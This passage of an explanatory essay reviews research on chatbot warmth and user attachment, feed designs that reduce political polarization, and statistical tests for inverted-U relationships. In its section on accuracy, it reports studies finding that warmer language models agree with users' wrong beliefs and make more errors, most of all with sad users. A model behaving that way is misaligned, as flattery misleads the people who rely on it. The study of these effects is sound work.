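Here $h$ is the model's activations and $v$ is the steering vector. If one number in $h$ is 2.0 and the matching number in $v$ is 0.4, the result is 2.4 at $\lambda = 1$, 2.2 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.6 at $\lambda = -1$. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. The experiment used $\lambda$ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model much smaller than the best systems.

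Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but users can undo them by asking it to act more like a tool. In simulated conversations, such requests shifted instructed models by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, but strongly steered models by less than 0.25. The unsteered model also shifted, so Kirk and colleagues mostly compare the two warm steering levels (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived steadily more relationship-seeking as the level rose, without a clear loss of coherence.

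The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, while the other half debated UK policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

### Appeal and attachment peak together

Participants rated their chatbot on scales from 0 to 100 after every conversation, and answered questions about attachment every Friday. The table shows how much higher the warm chatbots scored than the cold ones.

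| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | 6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

People found the chatbot most appealing at $\lambda = 0.5$ and less so at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that extreme warmth puts people off, much as an almost human robot does. Appeal seems to follow an inverted U, though the peak can be located only roughly because the study tested just five levels of $\lambda$.

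A system that maximizes appeal would settle at the level of warmth where people become most attached, because appeal, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at 0.5. Too much warmth puts people off, so the system would stay moderate without an imposed limit, but this only protects people from chatbots they would dislike anyway. Whatever makes extreme warmth unappealing probably also weakens attachment, since people don't grow fond of a chatbot that annoys them.

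Commercial chatbots may already be close to that level. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model corresponded to $\lambda = 0.28$, more than halfway from the unsteered Llama model to the peak. Scores had been rising by 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale. In another of their tests, one unit of $\lambda$ corresponded to 2.39 points, so the remaining 0.22 is about half a point, or roughly seven months at that pace. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different prompts and developers may have changed their approach since.

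### Liking less, missing more

People rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Developers often train models on preferences that people express after one short interaction, when warmth has its greatest advantage.

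Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, again faster with warmer chatbots. In a friendship, people may also become more attached as the novelty fades, but they usually feel better understood too. Kirk and colleagues compare the chatbot results with research on addiction, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less.

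The comparison may be too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people also feel sad on the last day of a holiday. Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell while their sadness rose. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who talk to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discusses emotional matters and the cold one discusses politics. But the classification uses only the direction of each change, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness are enough.

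To avoid relying on questionnaires alone, the researchers let participants either leave at once when the study ended or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Those who did had reported much more sadness about the end of their conversations than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9). People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of chats as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the two studies.

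Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but they were also common at the coldest level, so the warm and cold groups did not differ overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels.

### Mood, loneliness and health

Attachment would worry designers less if it came with better health. Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and another for social health (loneliness and social connections). The estimated effect on emotional health was the same for warm and cold chatbots (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). For social health, the estimated difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all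 but small average effects, good or bad, from a month of short conversations.

People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had a single session, so the emotional conversations may not have harmed them but only taken time from something more beneficial. The people who debated policy did better than the single-session group. Kirk and colleagues put that improvement at 0.09 standard deviations, but print an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which doesn't fit the estimate.

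The evidence of immediate benefits is better. Warm chatbots left people feeling 2.5 points more positive right after a conversation than cold ones did, although this advantage shrank over the month. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), participants were less lonely after a chatbot session than before it on each of seven consecutive days. After the session, they were also less lonely than a control group every day, significantly so on four days, but the differences on the other three could be due to chance. On the second day, for example, the average was 32.9 for chatbot users and 37.1 for the control group. Participants had underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

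These results are compatible with no change in health over a month. Feeling less lonely for an evening is a benefit, even if the person's questionnaire answers are the same four weeks later. This benefit would be left out of an objective based only on lasting health, but rewarding a chatbot only for immediate relief would also reward it for being needed again every evening.

Averages for the general population may also hide larger effects on a few people. A companion could help very lonely people more than others, and perhaps also harm them more. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits after the deaths of young users, and warn that vulnerable people may suffer harms their trial would not detect. They also did not study chatbots trained to provide therapy.

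### The amount of use

The dose depends on how much time people spend with a chatbot as well as how warm it is. Kirk and colleagues kept that time short, while Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) let it vary in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. In their four-week trial, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 a day each. The researchers assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

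The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, name the questionnaires, including a nine-item scale that scores emotional dependence from 1 to 5. None of the assigned conditions had a detectable effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whatever condition they were in. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the heaviest users' conversations were also more emotional and sometimes included pet names.

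Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The trial cannot separate these explanations because participants chose how much they used the chatbot, so it doesn't show that cutting back from two hours a day to one would make someone feel better. To test that, researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had 21 sessions, totaling at most three and a half hours in a month, were on average no worse off than people who had only one. If heavy use is harmful, the harm probably begins above that level.

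Because the number of sessions was fixed, Kirk and colleagues also couldn't test whether warmth makes people use chatbots more. That seems likely, since people who had talked to warm chatbots for a month were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. If heavier use harms people, warmth could do harm by increasing use, and neither trial could have detected this.

### What warmth costs in accuracy

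Kirk and colleagues found that sycophancy, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong, increased with warmth across the whole range they tested. The steered model's average score on sycophancy benchmarks rose from 36.9% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 88.6% at $\lambda = 1.5$. Moderate warmth is therefore not the best setting for avoiding sycophancy either. Scores on most of the other benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's for $\lambda$ between −1 and 1.

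In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Before and after training, they asked each model medical questions, trivia questions and questions that invite common misconceptions or conspiracy theories.

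| What the user's message contained | Additional errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A question only | 7.4 |
| A question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| A question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Errors on plain questions increased by an average of 7.4 percentage points, which is below the range of 10 to 30 given in the abstract. This is still large for models that originally made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The increase was greatest when users were sad, which is when people are especially likely to want a warm reply.

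Any additional training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower to 3 points higher than before. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they also told two models to be warm without retraining them. Errors increased again, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

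*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this conclusion, arguing that the conversations used for training may have caused the damage and that researchers need a control trained on the same data with no change of tone. The cold control partly answers this objection because it used the same conversations. However, a direct, concise style may itself improve accuracy, which would hide damage from the data. Ibrahim and colleagues partly concede this when they note that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. A neutral control would show how many of the 7.4 points are due to warmth.

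Some of the harm may also be avoidable. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a training method that made four models warmer and safer, with a modest loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test. It proposes that warmth and compliance correspond to two directions in a model's activations. If the directions are similar, pushing a model towards warmth also pushes it towards doing what users ask. On this account, warmth itself need not be the problem, and designers should look for training that raises warmth without raising compliance.

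Simply telling a model to be accurate can make it respond worse to users' feelings. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely too cold. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven respond badly to users' feelings more often, and about half of these new failures were severe. On a smaller set of conversations, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two of four models.

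A single warmth score therefore combines how much a chatbot acknowledges a user's feelings with how much it agrees with her, just as the scale that included both diligence and compulsive checking combined two different traits. A chatbot can acknowledge that a user is frightened without agreeing that her doctor is poisoning her. Designers who score the two separately can aim for more acknowledgement where it helps and less agreement where the user is wrong.

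### Company and government rules

OpenAI now treats emotional dependence as a safety problem. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company trained ChatGPT's default model to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fall short of the company's desired behaviour.

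The company reports its own score on this metric. The metric measures what the model writes, so the score could improve while users become more attached. A chatbot might score well by recommending friends and family in every sensitive conversation, yet be so pleasant that users prefer talking to it over talking to them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are not human if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. By July 2, 2026, a bill to amend the section containing these duties had passed an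 Assembly committee 12 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

The 2025 law doesn't mention emotional dependence or limit how long anyone can talk to a chatbot. A minor can dismiss its three-hour reminder and keep talking. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew more attached while talking for at most 10 minutes a day, so they would never have seen a three-hour reminder. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they refer users to crisis services. A higher number isn't clearly better or worse, because it can mean that more users are in distress or that the operator has become better at noticing distress.

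China's rules address dependence more directly. Five government agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists emotional dependency among the risks the authorities identified. According to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* (2026), providers must look for signs of emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they must also give users a convenient way to exit. An easy exit matters if people keep talking to a chatbot after they have stopped enjoying it.

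An article in Just Security urges the United States to follow China and treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of all ages, because American state laws focus on children and suicide. Of the measures in force, China's requirement to limit excessive use comes closest to a cap. Its effect will depend on what regulators count as excessive and on whether long use causes dependence or only accompanies it. A limit on hours would do little about the attachment that Kirk and colleagues observed, which grew in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes.

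## Reducing polarization

A feed full of political abuse can make people hate their neighbours, so some designers have built feeds that reduce polarization. Researchers distinguish ideological polarization, which is distance between policy positions, from affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of political opponents. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, two parties can propose nearly the same budget while their supporters loathe each other.

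Reducing either ideological or affective polarization could do harm. Voters hold a government accountable by threatening to replace it, but the threat is weak if the opposition would govern in much the same way. People also sometimes have good reason to dislike or distrust another group. If people who suffer unfair treatment grow fond of those who benefit from it, they may stop demanding change.

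### Party positions between the wars

In *Polarization, Fragmentation, and Democratic Deconsolidation in Interwar Europe*, Kaftan and Bormann (2025) examined whether both very high and very low polarization harm democracy. They studied 130 elections in 25 European democracies between 1919 and 1939, when democracy weakened or collapsed in about half of these countries. They argue that when parties are very far apart, parliaments become deadlocked and governments fear handing power to opponents who want to transform society. They also argue that when parties are very close, voters struggle to punish the government, party leaders collude, and politics comes to depend on personalities and favours.

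They coded each party's position on five matters: the economy, regional autonomy, nationalism aimed at minorities, rural interests, and parliamentary democracy itself. The distance between parties $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(p_{ik} - p_{jk})^2}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the position of party $i$ on matter $k$. A country's polarization at an election is the largest distance between any two of its parties, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kaftan and Bormann also calculated the effective number of parties, $1/\sum s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is a party's share of seats. Two equal parties count as 2, and a parliament split 60 to 40 counts as 1.92. The outcome was an index of electoral democracy in the following year from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that collects expert ratings of political systems.

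In their simplest model, which fits a straight line, more polarization went with more democracy. A curve fitted the data better and showed an inverted U, but its shape depended on the number of parties. If $P$ is polarization and $E$ the effective number of parties, the part of their model that varies with polarization is

$$(29.76 - 6.72E)\,P - (64.11 - 14.14E)\,P^2$$

With 2.5 parties, the effect of polarization is $12.96P - 28.76P^2$, where higher values mean a higher predicted democracy score. This peaks at a polarization of about 0.23. As the number of parties rises, the squared term shrinks, reaching zero at about 4.5 parties. Kaftan and Bormann find that polarization makes hardly any difference with six parties. They reason that extra parties fill the space between the extremes, which makes coalitions easier, and that no extreme party can then govern alone. Extra parties also give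 voters more choice where parties are close together. A level of disagreement that endangers a two-party system may therefore be harmless in a country with six parties.

There is much less evidence of harm from too little polarization than from too much. Only one election combined very low polarization with few parties and a low democracy score, the Greek election of June 1935. After an attempted coup, the Greek government made it much harder for opposition parties to compete and won all but 13 of the 300 seats. If its alliance counts as one party, the effective number of parties was about 1.1. Factions within the governing coalition then staged their own coup, and Greek democracy ended. Without this election, the simple inverted U is no longer statistically significant, although the version that accounts for the number of parties still is.

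Kaftan and Bormann use Greece as an example of their argument, but it fits poorly with the idea that similar parties endanger democracy. The parties in parliament were similar because the government had kept the others out, so the attack on democracy may have caused the low polarization. Parties that chose to move closer together might have had a very different effect.

Another weakness of the measure is that it gives each party one fixed position for the whole period, so measured polarization changes only when parties enter or leave parliament, not when a party becomes more moderate. A tiny extremist party can also determine a whole country's score. Kaftan and Bormann make no causal claim. To check whether failing democracies become polarized, they looked for a relation between polarization at an election and democracy in the same year or the year before, and mostly found none.

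### Severe polarization since 1950

In *What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?*, McCoy and Press (2022) studied the danger of too much polarization. They call polarization pernicious when it divides a society into mutually distrustful camps and political identity becomes a social identity. For the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, they counted the episodes since 1950 in which a democracy scored at least 3 out of 4 on V-Dem's polarization rating for at least two years.

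| What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The country's democratic rating fell | 26 |
| Polarization fell below 3 and the rating held | 16 |
| Polarization stayed high and the rating had held so far | 10 |

The country became authoritarian in 23 of the 26 episodes with a lower rating. Polarization later returned to pernicious levels in seven of the 16 episodes in which it had fallen.

A failure rate of one in two is alarming, but McCoy and Press give no comparable figure for less polarized democracies. Apart from the United States, all the countries were poorer or had a shorter democratic history, and such democracies may fail more often regardless of polarization. McCoy and Press say they do not claim that polarization caused the decline.

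They also found no country that reduced polarization and still lost its democratic rating. This offers limited reassurance, because an episode ends as soon as either happens, so no single episode can include both. Nepal, for example, is counted once as a country whose rating fell, between 2010 and 2012, and again as a success, between 2014 and 2020.

These figures can't simply be added to Kaftan and Bormann's curve, because the V-Dem experts judge how much political differences damage social relationships outside politics, which is closer to affective than to ideological polarization. The count gives a good reason to worry about extreme hostility, but it can't show how little hostility is best because it leaves out every country below 3.

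### Friendly contact and the will to protest

Psychologists have long tried to reduce hostility by bringing members of different groups together. Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006) and found that contact typically reduces prejudice. A later review, *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, covered only the 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. It also found that contact typically reduces prejudice, but with substantially weaker effects on ethnic and racial prejudice.

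Critics of this approach worry that friendly contact might distract disadvantaged people from the injustice they face. *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups to test whether those with more contact perceived less injustice, took or intended less collective action (such as protests and petitions), and were less supportive of reparative policies such as affirmative action.

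| Outcome | Correlation with contact | With positive contact, holding negative contact constant | With negative contact, holding positive contact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | −.07 | −.05 | .14 |
| Collective action | −.06 | .00 | .11 |
| Support for reparative policies | −.07 | .03 | .04 |

The overall correlations are in the direction the critics feared, but they are tiny. A correlation of −.07 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation between people. Reimer and Sengupta compare it with the average correlation of −.18 between contact and prejudice in minority groups. They also estimate that between a quarter and a third of studies would find the opposite relation, perhaps because contact sometimes shows people how much better off others are. But the correlation with perceived injustice was stronger, at −.13, in studies that measured direct, positive contact among adults.

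Reimer and Sengupta offer another explanation for the overall pattern. People who have more positive contact with the advantaged group tend to have less negative contact, and negative contact goes with a stronger sense of injustice. Using the smaller set of studies that measured both, Reimer and Sengupta held negative contact constant and concluded that positive contact was no longer related to any of the three outcomes. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because although almost no association remained for two of the outcomes, the estimate for perceived injustice was still −.05, with a 95% probability of being below zero.

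Nearly all the studies measured contact and attitudes at the same time, so the causation could also run the other way. People who are active in protests may avoid friendships with members of the advantaged group.

If Reimer and Sengupta's explanation is right, a mixed football club would leave the will to protest largely intact, because it adds good experiences. A feed that hides hostile posts might weaken that will, because it removes bad experiences, which were associated with a stronger sense of injustice. But these studies were about contact between social groups, and reading a rude post is a much weaker experience than facing discrimination at work, so any such effect of a feed would probably be small.

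### Feeds that move hostile posts down

In 2023, Jia and colleagues tested their anti-democratic attitude ratings on 1,380 Americans who supported or leaned towards one of the two main parties. Some participants spent about seven minutes on a mock feed of 60 real Facebook posts by political candidates, while others saw no feed. They all then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the researchers reversed this scale to measure animosity. The table shows how much lower animosity was than among people whose feed ranked posts by engagement, such as likes and shares.

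| What participants saw | Reduction in animosity, in points |
|---|---|
| No feed | 8.1 |
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | 5.0 |
| Posts in order of time | 4.8 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced by others | 4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | 3.2 (could be chance) |
| A balance of left and right | 1.0 (could be chance) |

A follow-up with 558 people used GPT-4's ratings instead of the experts' and found a reduction of 5.5 points. In both experiments, the effect was clear only among people weakly attached to their party.

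Showing posts chronologically worked just as well as ranking them by a social science construct, and is much simpler. But it may not work as well on a real platform. When Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election campaign, they found no significant effect on polarization.

Compared with seeing no feed, ranking by engagement seems to have raised animosity by about 8 points, and moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom prevented about 5 of those points. Downranking therefore undid part of the harm from engagement ranking, with no sign that it made people too calm by pushing animosity below the level among people who saw no feed. That level was also high, since animosity averaged about 75 out of 100 across the whole experiment, and a 5-point reduction still left most people disliking their opponents.

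Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved from a mock feed to a real one. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and reordered their feeds for ten days as they browsed. A language model checked each political post for the same eight attitudes, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. According to Northeastern University, the researchers removed no posts, and participants became about 2 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale if they were shown fewer hostile posts and about 2 points cooler if they were shown more.

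The threshold of four makes this system more lenient than the earlier one. The first section's accurate report of a mayor's bribes raised three of the eight ratings. If the newer model produced the same ratings, the post would not count as hostile and would keep its position.

This is good evidence that hostile posts cause some animosity, because the researchers controlled what people saw in their own feeds and feelings moved in both directions. But Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people about their feelings towards the other party and their emotions, which can't show whether calmer users became slower to notice a politician's misconduct, or less likely to vote or protest. A ten-day experiment also can't show whether a year of such ranking would lower animosity by 2 points or by 20.

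### Does less animosity protect democracy?

People often worry about animosity because they expect it to damage democracy, so in their first experiment Jia and colleagues also asked participants whether they supported undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party. None of the feeds changed the answers. Average support was only about 16 out of 100, so there wasn't much to reduce.

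The posts may also explain the result. Human coders gave 99% of a 200-post test set the lowest rating for support for undemocratic practices. Reordering the feed changed how many insults people saw far more than how often they saw someone defending such practices.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied whether people encountered agreement or disagreement, and whether it came from their own side or the other. It found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or anti-democratic practices. Jia and colleagues note that a large earlier study by Voelkel and colleagues also found that support for undemocratic practices was harder to change with short interventions than animosity was.

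These null results don't prove that animosity is harmless to democracy. In the 2026 experiment, each extra point of affective polarization at the start was associated with about 0.10 points more support for anti-democratic practices. Even if animosity caused all of that difference, reducing it by 5 points would lower support by only half a point. The experiment would probably have missed such a change, because its estimates had a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Still, a designer who wants to protect democracy shouldn't treat a fall in animosity as proof of success.

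### The case against a right level

The inverted U suggests that a moderate level of polarization is best. Rostbøll (2024), in *Polarization and the Democratic System*, rejects this "Goldilocks point". He argues that there are several kinds of polarization, and that the kind a country has matters more than the amount.

He adds two more kinds of polarization to the ideological and affective kinds. Partisan sorting occurs when each party becomes uniform in its ideology or in the social groups it represents. Intransigent polarization is an unwillingness to learn from opponents or compromise with them, whatever one's own views are. A radical who wants to abolish all taxes may be happy to bargain for a small cut, while a centrist may refuse to negotiate with anyone. A system designed to reduce ideological distance would try to moderate the radical's views, even though the centrist is the one blocking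 a budget agreement.

Even a single kind of polarization may not have a right level. Two parties far apart on taxes may be less dangerous than two that differ slightly on whether the loser of an election must step down. Reducing hostility raises a different problem, because democracy needs citizens to respect each other as equals, and Rostbøll points out that respect isn't halfway between hatred and love. Someone can detest her opponents and still defend their right to vote, and making her dislike them half as much would not by itself make her respect them more.

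Rostbøll also asks whether people have good reasons for their feelings. If a party really is corrupt, or shuts some citizens out of politics, then anger at it is a response to the problem, and reducing the anger leaves the problem in place. A platform that minimised polarization in 1910 would probably have buried the campaign for women's right to vote. He concedes that very few actual cases of affective polarization may be justified in this way. People often see wrongs where there are none, and even justified anger can start a cycle of hostility.

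Jia and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 show how this objection applies to feeds. A post scores 2 instead of 1 for "support for undemocratic practices" if it contains emotion or exaggeration, even if it supports no such practice. Suppose officials close the polling stations in a district that votes against them, and a resident writes a furious post about it. Read literally, the instructions would give her post a 2 because it is emotional, even though it opposes an undemocratic practice.

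Finally, Rostbøll argues that different parts of politics call for different behavior. Legislators have to compromise, while election campaigns should offer voters clear alternatives. Protest movements often use confrontation to draw attention to neglected problems. He sets a minimum standard of respect for all of them, which rules out treating opponents as enemies to eradicate. A social media feed may show a senator's statement, a campaign advertisement and a call to protest one after another, and a single rule for all three would ignore their different roles.

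This is a convincing case against combining eight attitudes into one score. With separate scores, a feed could rank calls for violence as low as possible, since no one has shown that a democracy needs any, without demoting accurate accusations.

But a designer who has separated the kinds of polarization must still decide how much of each to allow. Rostbøll says there may be a golden mean for the amount of emotion in politics, because too little is apathy and too much crowds out discussion. He also writes that different arenas can tolerate different levels as well as different kinds. His argument therefore rules out a single right level of polarization in general more clearly than it rules out a best level of one kind, such as policy disagreement between two parties in an election.

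### Evidence that could decide between them

Researchers could begin with the interwar data. If the harm at high polarization comes from parties that oppose democracy, as Rostbøll's argument suggests, it should disappear when Kaftan and Bormann's measure leaves out parties' positions on democracy. If the harm comes from the distance between parties, most of the curve should remain. Kaftan and Bormann have already tested the five issues in their measure separately and found weaker, often insignificant results, so attitudes to democracy alone don't seem to produce the curve. This slightly favours the inverted U, but a yes-or-no code for opposing democracy is crude, and 130 elections are few for such fine distinctions.

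Kaftan and Bormann cite survey research on affective polarization by Janssen and Turkenburg, who found less support for democracy among people who dislike their political opponents very little, as well as among those who dislike them a great deal. People with little dislike may be fond of their opponents, or they may not care about politics at all. If only the indifferent people show weak support for democracy, the problem is apathy, which a feed that makes people friendlier needn't cause. If the friendly people also show weak support, affective polarization can be too low.

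An experiment could test whether the reasons for distrust matter. Researchers would find towns where residents distrust the local government equally, but where an independent audit has found corruption in only some. They would calm political discussion in a randomly chosen half of each type of town and track whether residents vote, complain and get the corruption stopped. On Rostbøll's view, the same fall in distrust should do harm mainly in the corrupt towns. If there is one right level of distrust, the effect should depend on how far distrust falls, whether or not the government is corrupt. To test Rostbøll's claim about different parts of politics, researchers could compare the effects of calmer discussion during a campaign and during budget negotiations.

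Part of the dispute would remain even then, because the two sides may disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Kaftan and Bormann's democracy index covers elections and the freedoms of expression and association, but they deliberately left out the protection of minority rights. A country could score well on the index while most citizens calmly ignored the mistreatment of a small group. Someone who cares about that group might think the country has too little conflict.

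## How to test whether more stops being better

Kaftan and Bormann used a quadratic regression to find their inverted U between polarization and democracy, and most researchers who look for such curves use the same method. It is easy to run, but it often shows a decline where the outcome has only leveled off. Raising the construct further does harm only if the outcome actually declines.

### The usual test

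A regression finds the line or curve that lies closest to a set of data, usually by making the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. A quadratic regression fits the curve

$$y = a + bx + cx^2$$

where $x$ is the level of the construct and $y$ is the outcome. If $c$ is negative, the curve is an inverted U with its peak at $x = -b/2c$. Researchers usually report an inverted U if $c$ is negative and statistically significant, which means that chance alone would produce an estimate so far from zero less than 5% of the time. Careful ones also check that the peak lies within the range of their data.

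Suppose researchers study 100 people at each of five levels of a construct. The outcome averages 0 at level 1 and 7 at every higher level.

| Level | Average outcome | Fitted quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.4 |

The averages never fall as the level rises, but the fitted quadratic curve peaks at level 3.7 and then drops. A quadratic curve cannot rise and then stay flat, so if it bends to fit the flattening, it must then come down. If scores within each level have a standard deviation of 5 points, the squared term is more than seven standard errors from zero, which most journals would accept as overwhelming evidence. If the researchers drop the people at level 1, the fitted curve becomes a flat line at 7, so the apparent harm at level 5 comes entirely from those people.

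Lind and Mehlum proposed a stricter version in 2010, which also requires the curve to rise significantly at the low end and fall significantly at the high end. The example passes this test too, since the fitted slope at level 5 is −2.6, more than four standard errors below zero. Simonsohn points out in *Two-lines* (2017) that such tests are valid only if the true relation is quadratic. He found that, under realistic conditions, a quadratic regression can indicate a U-shape every time when the true relation is $y = \log(x)$, which never turns.

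The method can also miss a real fall. If the five averages were 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4, the outcome would fall between the fourth and fifth levels, but the best-fitting quadratic would be a straight line that rises by 1.4 per level.

*Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* (Kostyshak, 2017) attributes the problem with quadratic regressions to unevenly spread data. A regression fits most closely where there is most data, and its shape elsewhere is largely a by-product of that fit. If most people in a survey are between 20 and 40, a quadratic curve provides little evidence about life satisfaction at 70. Excess is by definition at one end of a scale, where there are often few observations.

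### The two-lines test

In *Two Lines* (2018), the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed an alternative test, which fits one straight line to people with low levels of the construct and another to people with high levels. The relation is an inverted U if the first line rises, the second falls and both slopes are statistically significant. The test does not assume a particular shape, because a straight line gives the average slope over a range even where the true relation is curved.

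The difficulty lies in choosing where to split the data. Simonsohn, in *R/twolines.R*, the program that runs the test, does it as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve of the outcome against the construct, letting the data determine its shape and adjusting for any other variables.
2. Ignore the lowest and highest tenths of the data, and find the highest point of the curve in between.
3. Mark the flat region around that point, which contains every level where the curve plus one standard error exceeds the peak.
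4. Split the data at the median of the flat region, fit a line to each side, and note how many standard errors each slope is from zero. Call these numbers $t_1$ and $t_2$.
5. Move the split to the quantile $t_2/(t_1+t_2)$ of the flat region.
6. Fit the two lines again, and report an inverted U if the slopes have opposite signs and each has a p-value below .05.

Simonsohn calls the fifth step the Robin Hood procedure because it takes data from the stronger line and gives it to the weaker one. Suppose the flat region runs from 4 to 6, with people spread evenly across it, and the lower slope is 6 standard errors from zero while the upper slope is 2. The split goes at the 2/(6 + 2) = 0.25 quantile of that region, which moves it from 5 to 4.5. This adds people to the upper line, where a fall becomes easier to detect, and removes them from the lower line, whose slope is already easy to detect.

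Researchers must fit the two lines without forcing them to meet. In the five-level example, a split at level 3 gives an upper line through three averages of 7, so its slope is 0 and the test correctly shows no fall. If the researchers forced the lines to meet at level 3, the best-fitting lines would meet at a value of 8, and the upper line would drop by 0.6 per level even though the averages never fall.

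Simonsohn compared the methods on simulated data. The quadratic had what he calls a "comically high" false-positive rate, and the Robin Hood procedure detected real U-shapes more often than any other way of choosing the split. Splitting at the peak of the fitted quadratic, which he and his colleague Leif Nelson had recommended in 2014, performed worst.

A reader named Yair Heller found that the original test wrongly reported a U-shape about 20% of the time when outcomes varied more in one range than in the other. Simonsohn corrected this with robust standard errors, which don't assume equal variation throughout. *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017) describes the exchange, but its author doesn't accept the significance-testing framework both men used. There is a practical reason to share that doubt, since the test gives only a yes or a no, and a designer also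 needs to know how steep a decline is consistent with the data.

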